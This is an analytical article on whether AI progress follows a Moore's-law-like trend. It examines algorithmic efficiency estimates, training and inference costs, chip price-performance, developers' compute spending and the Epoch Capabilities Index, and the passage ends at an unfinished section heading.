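### More than one halving time

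Forethought used the paper's first version to compare the compute saving under growing compute budgets with the saving under a fixed one. From 2017 to 2025, the measured saving was 21,400× for developers who kept up with the compute frontier, but 155× at a constant 10^18 operations. The compute needed halved about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Almost all of the 155× comes from the switch to transformers, so a developer who had already switched gained far less.

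In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes says he thinks better learning methods other than the transformer and the rebalancing of size and data have saved less than 10× since 2018. That is about 1.3× a year, or a halving every 32 months. His estimate excludes better data and techniques for handling long texts. He finds it suspicious that Gundlach's team came so close to the eight-month estimate while leaving out techniques that should have contributed to it.

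The rate also depends on which old method is the baseline. For a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer, because the team assumed that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant 2× saving. So a steep trend relative to an old design doesn't guarantee progress relative to the designs that developers use now.

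Part of the measured rate reflects spending, because the team assumed that frontier training compute grows 4.2-fold a year. If that growth slowed, the savings from existing scale-dependent methods would grow more slowly, even if researchers kept finding new techniques at the same pace. Researchers might also find fewer techniques, because a method that only helps in large runs can look unpromising in a small test.

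However, two large changes are a very small sample. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing the team's summary, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, asked what might happen after a third change.

### Which advances need large computers

In May 2025, a University of Chicago group had drawn a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), between compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. From published results, the group estimated gains of 20× to 50× for the transformer, 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts designs and about 5× to 7× for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. It classed all three as compute-dependent. The gains from compute-independent advances were much smaller, such as 1.7× each for rotary position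 encoding and layer normalisation.

Henry Josephson, a member of the group, estimated that perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain was compute-dependent in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a summary for Epoch AI's newsletter. On a log scale, the group's estimates imply a share of 86% to 89%, close to the 88% that Gundlach's team found.

The Chicago group also trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1× means the technique raised the compute needed.

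| Technique | Group's label | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (a faster way to run attention on the chip) | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention (a version that needs less memory) | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

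These results only weakly support the group's labels, though the group read them as support. The combined gain from the "independent" techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, whereas a scale-independent gain would have held steady. Neither "dependent" technique showed a benefit at either size, so the experiment can't confirm that they help in large runs.

The reported gain of 0.96× for sparse attention at the larger size also looks wrong. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the unmodified model, so it must have matched the unmodified model before training ended. By the group's definition, that is a gain of more than 1×. Correcting the figure would strengthen the case that sparse attention improves with scale. But the runs lasted 50,000 steps, and full training takes about 600,000, so they may provide little evidence about fully trained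 models.

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might progress, objected that developers can extrapolate from small experiments. He added that progress hadn't slowed even though few organisations could afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal a gain that depends on compute.

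Researchers disagree about how much compute mixture-of-experts designs save. Gundlach's team treated the saving as at most 2× and left the question of how it grows with scale for later work. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted scaling laws to these designs and found that their advantage over ordinary transformers grows with compute. Forethought cites that paper's estimate of 7× at 10^22 operations and another paper's estimate of 20× at 10^20. A LessWrong commenter suggested that earlier comparisons came out lower because they gave both designs the same ratio of data to parameters, which puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage because they need more data per parameter. If the higher estimates are right, even more of the progress at the frontier depends on scale.

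### Better data

Neither group varied the training data, but *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes an experiment that did. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers picked one published recipe for building a model and one public text collection. They then trained models on different pairings of recipe and collection, using up to 10^19 operations. Because losses on different texts aren't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

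At the largest scale, six years of better recipes cut the compute needed by 3.7×, and six years of better data cut it by 12×. Together they cut it by about 15×, well short of the 44× that the two gains would give if they multiplied. The combined reduction works out to 1.57× a year, or a halving every 18.4 months, which is almost exactly the rate in the popular version of the claim.

The match is probably a coincidence. The result depends on the recipes and texts chosen for each year, and on benchmarks that are mostly multiple-choice questions in English. For example, models trained on the Pile, a collection with a lot of code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than models trained on the earlier text from 2019, perhaps because so little of the Pile resembles the questions.

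The balance between data and recipes may also differ in large models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from carefully filtered text because they have little capacity to waste. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until using all the data worked best. Filtering would then help small developers most, unlike the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Many recipe improvements, on the other hand, are meant to keep very large training runs stable, so an experiment at 10^19 operations captures little of their benefit.

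Ho also thinks better data explains some progress that scale-dependence can't. For instance, models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute.

These experiments cover only pre-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Forethought expects the gain from reasoning training to depend on scale too, because this training reinforces a model's successes and a weak model rarely succeeds. No study has yet measured how the gain changes with compute.

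## What the best models cost to train and to use

A developer that learns to train a model with half the compute can save the money or spend it on a better model. Frontier developers have mostly chosen the better model, and they have also raised their budgets. Their largest training runs have therefore become far more expensive during the same years that matching an older result has become far cheaper.

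### Training bills

Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard reports that frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year and training cost 3.5-fold, with better chips accounting for the difference. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence for any of them, because the chip figure starts only in 2023 and Epoch AI may have used similar chip prices to calculate training costs.

As another check, Epoch AI estimates the training cost of individual models in 2023 dollars. It assigns each model a share of the computers' price based on how long the model spent in training.

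| Model | Date | Operations in training | Cost | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | 5.3 × 10^17 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $500 million | 1.0 × 10^18 |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training costs rose 250-fold in just over five years, or about 2.9× a year, while training compute rose about 4.2× a year. A dollar therefore bought about 1.4 times as many operations each year. That is close to the chip trend, although the cost figures are heavily rounded.

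The cost rises more slowly across the full list of models, by 2.4× a year. That list starts in 2016 and includes models for vision, games and biology, so the dashboard's 3.5× is the better guide to frontier language models. The cost doubles every nine and a half months at 2.4× a year, and every six and a half months at 3.5×.

### How fast chips improve

The computing performance that a dollar buys in AI chips rose 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation.

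Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. A forecast made in early 2024 from the recent trend would have missed the jump, and one made in late 2025 might be too high.

Even so, a longer comparison suggests that 49% a year is a reasonable average. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016. That is also a gain of about 49% a year, between Moore's rate for transistors (41%) and House's rate for chip performance (59%). AI chips have improved at roughly the rate of Moore's law, so any faster fall in the cost of AI must come from something other than better chips.

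The measure uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads rarely reach, and it leaves out the cost of the rest of the server. Its prices also aren't comparable across companies. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer nearly six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, but Epoch AI priced it at what Google pays to have it made, whereas the Nvidia price includes Nvidia's profit.

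Many developers rent their chips, and rents have been rising. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, a 2026 blog post, reports that short-term rental prices have risen more than 40% since February. At those prices, the same money rents about 30% less compute. The post adds that Google is reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, about twice the short-term rate. A shortage can therefore make computing more expensive for developers even while chips become cheaper to buy relative to their performance.

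### Two bills, eighteen months apart

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. Combined with the 1.49-fold annual gain from chips, this cuts the dollar cost of reaching that level about 4-fold a year, or 8-fold in eighteen months. Meanwhile, the cost of training a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year, or about 6.5-fold in eighteen months.

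| | Today | Eighteen months later |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model as good as today's best | $100 million | $12.5 million |
| Training the new best model | $100 million | about $650 million |

The new frontier model then costs about 52 times as much as a copy of the old one. The claim of a new Moore's law holds for the first row (with a factor of eight rather than two) but not for the second.

The factor of eight combines the 8.4-month estimate, which comes from models published between 2012 and 2023, with a chip trend from sales between 2023 and 2025. The fall over eighteen months would be about 5× with the slow chip growth before mid-2024, and about 12× with the later annual doubling. Rising rents would lower all of these figures for a developer that rents its chips.

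### One training run and a research programme

All these costs cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a developer also pays for experiments, abandoned attempts and staff. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025, based on press reports of the company's projections. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers.

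OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The article uses about $200 million as the model's pre-training cost in a worked example, but a footnote suggests a cost slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. At either figure, the run cost no more than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

A company that repeats a known result can skip most of the search that led to it. The cost of one training run is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of a copy, but it is far less than the first developer paid.

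GPT-5 shows that the costs of training and using a model don't always rise or fall together. Each earlier numbered generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI hasn't published the amounts.

Epoch AI's explanation is that developers had typically spent about a hundredth as much compute on post-training as on pre-training, but new methods for reasoning models, from around September 2024, made extra post-training much more effective. A developer could then cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In the worked example, $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training become $20 million and $2 million, so the total falls about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between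 benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But post-training takes a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs specialised data that OpenAI would have had to collect. OpenAI was also in a hurry to catch up with Anthropic, whose models were better at coding, and a smaller model with more post-training was the quicker way to do it. Epoch AI's Josh You said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5's weak coding as a disaster.

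GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 but its final training run cost less, which is unusual for a new frontier model. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably still took more compute to develop, because OpenAI's research spending was rising so quickly.

The saving is also hard to repeat. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. After that, each large increase in post-training would add substantially to total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

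GPT-5 fits a wider pattern. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold growth each year would have produced a 56-fold increase. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were much larger but didn't clearly beat their rivals. The 5× and 3.5× trends describe the biggest training runs, which don't always produce the best models.

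### The price of running a record-setter

Customers pay for training only indirectly, through the price of using a model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of using the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Their estimate covers the models that set a new record on each of their three benchmarks.

Token prices were generally falling at the time, but each record took many more tokens or a larger model. If the price of inference falls tenfold and the next improvement needs 100 times as much inference, the bill still rises tenfold. OpenAI's o3 was an extreme case, costing about $3,000 a task at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

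These rates are based on only five record-setting models in mathematics, five in software and seven in science. The period includes the switch to reasoning models, which made answers much longer. A one-off change of that size produces a very high annual rate when the data cover only nineteen months, so these rates are a poor basis for predicting later years.

More recent releases have brought some costs down. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). These savings are for a given piece of work, so a customer who uses the newer model for longer and harder jobs can still have a larger bill.

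### How much of the progress came from spending more?

If record scores cost more and more to produce, some of the apparent progress in AI is really growth in spending. Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much by fitting two equations to the same data:

logit(score) = α + β × t

logit(score) = α + β′ × t + γ × log(cost)

β is the yearly improvement regardless of what the models cost to run, and β′ is the yearly improvement at constant cost. If β′ is much smaller than β, higher spending accompanied much of the improvement.

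| Benchmark | Data | Price points | Yearly trend | Yearly trend at constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Price-performance frontier | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond | All models | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | Record-setters | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mock AIME | Price-performance frontier | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| Mock AIME | Record-setters | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Price-performance frontier | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
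| SWE-bench Verified | Record-setters | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The paper's statement that roughly half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending comes from the first row, where the trend drops from 1.30 to 0.68. A model that starts at 50% would score 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% after a year at the second.

In the same regression, the coefficient on cost is 0.57, which the paper's other estimates imply is the gain for each tenfold increase in cost. Paying ten times as much at a given date would raise a score of 50% to about 64%. Waiting a year and paying the same therefore raised scores slightly more than paying ten times as much.

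The share of progress that came from higher spending, about half, depends on how fast spending grew in this sample. Dividing the drop in the trend, 0.62, by 0.57 gives 1.09 powers of ten, so the cost of running these models rose about 12-fold a year. If it had only doubled each year, higher spending would have accounted for about a fifth of the progress.

Among the seven record-setters, the result disappears. The trend is 1.00 with or without the adjustment, and the coefficient on cost is practically zero. This is probably because the seven records lie almost on a straight line, so the date alone accounts for 97% of the variation and leaves little for cost to explain. The regression would also have struggled to separate cost from date if the two had risen together, but then the standard error of the trend would have grown enormously, and it rose only from 0.076 to 0.10. Samples this small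 are unreliable. In the mathematics records, for example, the coefficient on cost, taken literally, means that spending more lowers the score.

The paper also charts the record-setters' unadjusted trend (1.00) against the larger sample's trend at constant cost (0.68). By that comparison, about a third of the progress was associated with spending. The share for this benchmark is therefore a half, a third or nothing, depending on which models are used to measure progress.

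The one-half figure also describes an association. Models that cost more to run are often larger and took more compute to train, so adjusting for running cost may also remove some of the benefit of better training.

Higher spending seems to have mattered a good deal for science questions and much less for mathematics and coding. The paper also tracks the scores of models below a fixed cost limit, which needs no regression. On GPQA Diamond, those scores levelled off while the best score at any price kept rising. On the other two benchmarks, models at every budget kept improving. On the mock AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run could match what a $1.00 model had scored about three months earlier. This is consistent with the regressions, in which holding cost constant lowered the larger sample's trend by only 15% in mathematics and 19% in software.

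### Ord's argument about inference

In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that developers were increasingly achieving progress by spending more on inference. Developers can spread the cost of training over all of a model's users, but they pay for inference every time the model is used. If a model needs 30 times as many tokens to reach its best results, each use costs 30 times as much.

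Ord's argument concerns reinforcement learning, the post-training method behind reasoning models. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Ord thinks most of the benefit comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning well, and a smaller part from improving answers of the same length. In the first reasoning models, reinforcement learning added perhaps 1% to the cost of training, but the headline results took about 30 times as much inference.

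Ord used two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. They show that 100 times as much inference raised the score on a set of AIME problems from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% with reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much of it (100 × 100). Later comparisons between OpenAI models seemed to fit the same pattern, in which ten times as much reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as three times as much inference.

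Developers could accept such poor returns while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes training as a whole 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord concluded that developers would have to rely more on inference for further gains, which would keep the best performance expensive.

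Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the costs last. Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. The cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Token use fell almost ninefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled, and the whole saving came from shorter reasoning.

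The article estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls by very roughly 5× to 10× a year, which agrees with the better estimates based on the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. If a complex job costs $50,000 with the first system able to do it, a tenfold annual fall would bring the cost down to $500 after two years. The article adds that very small models may never manage some kinds of work, and that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained on the output of larger ones.

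It also gives reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts have no numbers on their horizontal axes and only a few data points. In one outside study, an improved reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost.

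Ord and his critic are largely describing different customers. A company that needs an ability as soon as it exists will pay a high price for long reasoning, while one that can wait a year will pay a fraction of that.

They do disagree about how much models improve without longer answers, and the regressions are some evidence against Ord's view. Developers used reinforcement learning mainly for mathematics and coding, where progress depended least on inference cost. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this training raised scores there without directly making the models more expensive to run. But their data end in November 2025, too early to test Ord's prediction about what happens once reinforcement learning is no longer cheap.

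### What the companies spend

Total spending on compute at Anthropic and OpenAI is growing about as fast as the cost of the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. It reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

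The figures show how three developers split their spending between making models and running them. The entries for 2025 come from Epoch AI, which used press reports for Anthropic and stock market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The 2026 entry comes from an analysis of Anthropic's filing by Tom's Hardware.

| Company and period | Compute for research and training | Compute for serving customers |
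|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million |

The 2026 research figure includes Anthropic's own use of its models. Neither column includes free public access, which cost at most $640 million. Even so, all three companies used more compute to develop models than to serve customers. Ord wrote that frontier developers already spend more on running their models than they did on training them. That may be true if training means only the final runs, but not if it includes these companies' research programmes.

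Anthropic's accounts also show that the price of a frontier model is a poor guide to what it costs to run. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the company's revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold, so serving costs fell from 88% of revenue to 15%. Anthropic therefore has room to cut prices without any technical progress. Serving costs might have taken a somewhat larger share of revenue if Anthropic had been able to get enough chips to meet demand. Marketing and payments to the firms that resell its models took a further 19%.

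Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its compute bill. The bill was 251% of revenue in early 2025 and 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). But according to the same article, sales growth is slowing and the company is paying more for scarce computing power, including about $3.1 billion a month to SpaceX.

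Other companies are building on the same scale. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier.

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, so those contracts alone would cost about one and a half times its current sales.

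## Capability scores and the length of a model generation

According to the Moore's law claim, a new generation of language models arrives every one to two years. Release dates are enough to check this if a generation means a new number in a product's name, but if it means a fixed improvement in ability, checking the claim requires measuring ability first.

### Release dates

OpenAI's GPT series has the longest run of numbered models.

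| Model | Release | Days since previous | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | | |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 248 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 469 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,020 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 29 |
| GPT-6 | early September 2026 | about 395 | 13 |

The last gap is approximate because OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* gives no exact day for GPT-6. The average gap is about 20 months, which fits the claim, but only two of the five gaps lasted between one and two years. The second and third gaps were each roughly twice as long as the one before, and continuing that pattern would have put GPT-5 in autumn 2028.

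The gaps between models also depend on what counts as a release. If GPT-3's release is dated to November 2021, when the public got access, it came 33 months after GPT-2 and 16 months before GPT-4.

Anthropic and Google have released new generations at more regular intervals. By Epoch AI's release dates, Anthropic took 15 months to go from Claude 3 to Claude 4 and 14 more to reach Claude Opus 5. Google's first three whole-numbered Gemini versions came 12 and 11 months apart. If generations are counted by name alone, "every one to two years" fairly describes the period since 2024.

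### What a new number stands for

A company can give a model any name it likes. Before GPT-5, each whole-number step in OpenAI's GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase in training compute, but it no longer does. Altman said in February 2025 that GPT-5 would be a system combining several of the company's technologies, including its reasoning model o3.

OpenAI has since published figures showing that pre-training improved unevenly from one version to the next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of successive models on text kept out of their training data. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the post, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same, although they came out nearly three years apart. Most of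 the recent improvement came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

Users still noticed a large difference between those two models, because the measure leaves out most of what changed. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its loss, as Pachocki acknowledges in a list of limitations that Mint's *Explained* reproduces. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison.

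### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single test is suitable for comparing the capabilities of models from different years. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but only 1% of the mock AIME. GPT-5 solved 91% of the mock AIME and 27% of the much harder FrontierMath. Researchers can't measure GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 with GSM8K, which is too easy, or with FrontierMath, which is too hard for GPT-4.

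The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by linking tests through the models that took more than one of them. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which borrows from item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point. WeirdML and the ARC-AGI puzzles have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes.

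| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the whole table of results. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, companies or training compute, so a steady rise over time isn't built into it.

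The formula works equally well on any numerical scale, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. All other scores are relative to those two.

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI researchers Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry switched the index to a Bayesian method, which calculates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best estimate. The published score is now the average of that range. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Its main benefit is that Epoch AI can now estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Epoch AI estimates a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

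The new method can't handle a perfect score, so Epoch AI enters 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. Under the formula, a score of 99.9% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope implies an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies only 22. A model's other results limit the effect, but the newest models, which people most want to compare, have the most scores of 100%.

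Differences between subjects can also be lost in a single score. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated a separate score for each field. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points more than Fable 5.1, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. The best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

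The faster trend, about 14 points a year, has been steady. The record score rose 13 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and another 12 in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. The slower trend, about 6 points a year, averages two very different years. In the year after March 2023 no model clearly improved on GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus then overtook it by only 0.3 points. Over the following year, the best score among models without reasoning rose 11 points. The two trends therefore differ partly because GPT-4 had an unusual head start, although Epoch AI found in separate tests that progress had sped up on three of four measures.

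GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a gain that large takes about 20 months, compared with four years at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. If a generation means a gain of this size, the claim that a generation lasts "one to two years" fits the period since late 2024 but not the time before it.

Smaller steps in OpenAI's numbering give a more mixed picture.

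| Step | Time between releases | ECI points gained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | nearly 24 months | 11 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 5 months | 12 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 8½ months | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | about 4 months | 7 to 10 |

GPT models have gained roughly 10 points with each half version number, which is surprisingly consistent for marketing names. The time each gain took varied almost sixfold. Score changes between tenths of a version have been less consistent. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, while GPT-5.2 scored almost 4 points higher than GPT-5.1. The o-series reasoning models fell outside this numbering, even though o3 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4.

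The last row of the table gives a range because GPT-6 Astra's score changed from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in November. Three points is more than two months of progress at the current pace, so small differences between neighbouring models don't mean much.

The frontier also no longer advances in distinct generations. From o1-mini to Fable 5, the record rose in twelve steps of about 2 points each. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and no later model has led for nearly as long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead then changed 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

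These small steps help explain why many people found GPT-5 disappointing. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that critics compared GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. The index supports this, since GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

The most recent scores are above the trend. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point.

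### Why "twice as capable" has no meaning

The ECI formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so Epoch AI could subtract 100 from every ability and every difficulty without changing any expected score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then have 30 points and GPT-5 would have 50, so GPT-5 would look 67% more capable instead of 15%. Neither percentage is meaningful, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Similarly, a day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one at 10, because zero is just the freezing point of water.

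A claim that models become "twice as capable" every so many months requires a scale with a true zero, like the transistor counts Moore used. The ECI has no true zero, so it can't support such a claim.

Differences between scores are more meaningful than ratios, but they still depend on the formula's assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. Another curve might fit the results about as well but widen some gaps and narrow others. Researchers also tend to write new benchmarks that will separate the next few models, so the shape of the trend depends partly on which benchmarks exist. The order of the models is much more reliable than the exact distances between them.

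A gain in capability score can meaningfully be described as multiplying a model's odds of success, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A score of 80% on a benchmark, for example, means odds of 4 to 1. Under the formula, a gain of g points multiplies the odds by e^(αg), where α is the benchmark's slope, so linear growth in the capability score means exponential growth in the odds. A year's gain of 14 points multiplies the odds about 19-fold on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and about 3-fold on one with WeirdML's.

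### Percentages and odds

Many charts of "exponential" progress use neither of these scales. They plot the percentage of questions a model gets right, which can't exceed 100.

*Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticizes four such charts that Ethan Mollick published in March 2026. One showed scores on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, with a fitted curve that doubled every 237 days. The curve had reached 87% by 5 March, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. Mollick's curve for GPQA Diamond had already reached the maximum score and was higher than the actual scores of the latest eight models.

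The post recommends a logistic curve instead, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. That shape is right for a percentage, but the post wrongly treats the levelling off as evidence against exponential improvement in AI. A percentage has to level off near 100 however fast the models are improving, and it follows a logistic curve when the odds of success grow exponentially.

Kaliaperumal therefore measured progress on SWE-bench Verified in odds. Across 14 models from October 2024 to July 2026, the odds of solving a problem rose 5.8-fold a year. At that rate, a model family that starts at 10% would reach about 39% after one year and 79% after two.

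| Years | Odds of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 39% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 3 | 22 | 96% |
| 4 | 126 | 99% |

The annual factor never changes, yet the score gains 40 points in the second year and only 3 in the fourth.

The 5.8 figure is uncertain because the time trend accounts for 78% of the variation and the data mix company-reported scores with scores from independent testers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in October 2024 and GPT-5.5 scored 85.1% in April 2026, so the odds grew only about 3.3× a year over that period. Eleven weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%, which more than quadrupled the odds. Part of that jump may come from the change of tester, since OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's score itself and an independent tester measured Sol's.

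Odds also become very sensitive to small changes in score near 100%. Going from 96% to 97% raises the odds by a third, but on SWE-bench Verified that takes only five more solved problems out of 500.

### Benchmarks that run out

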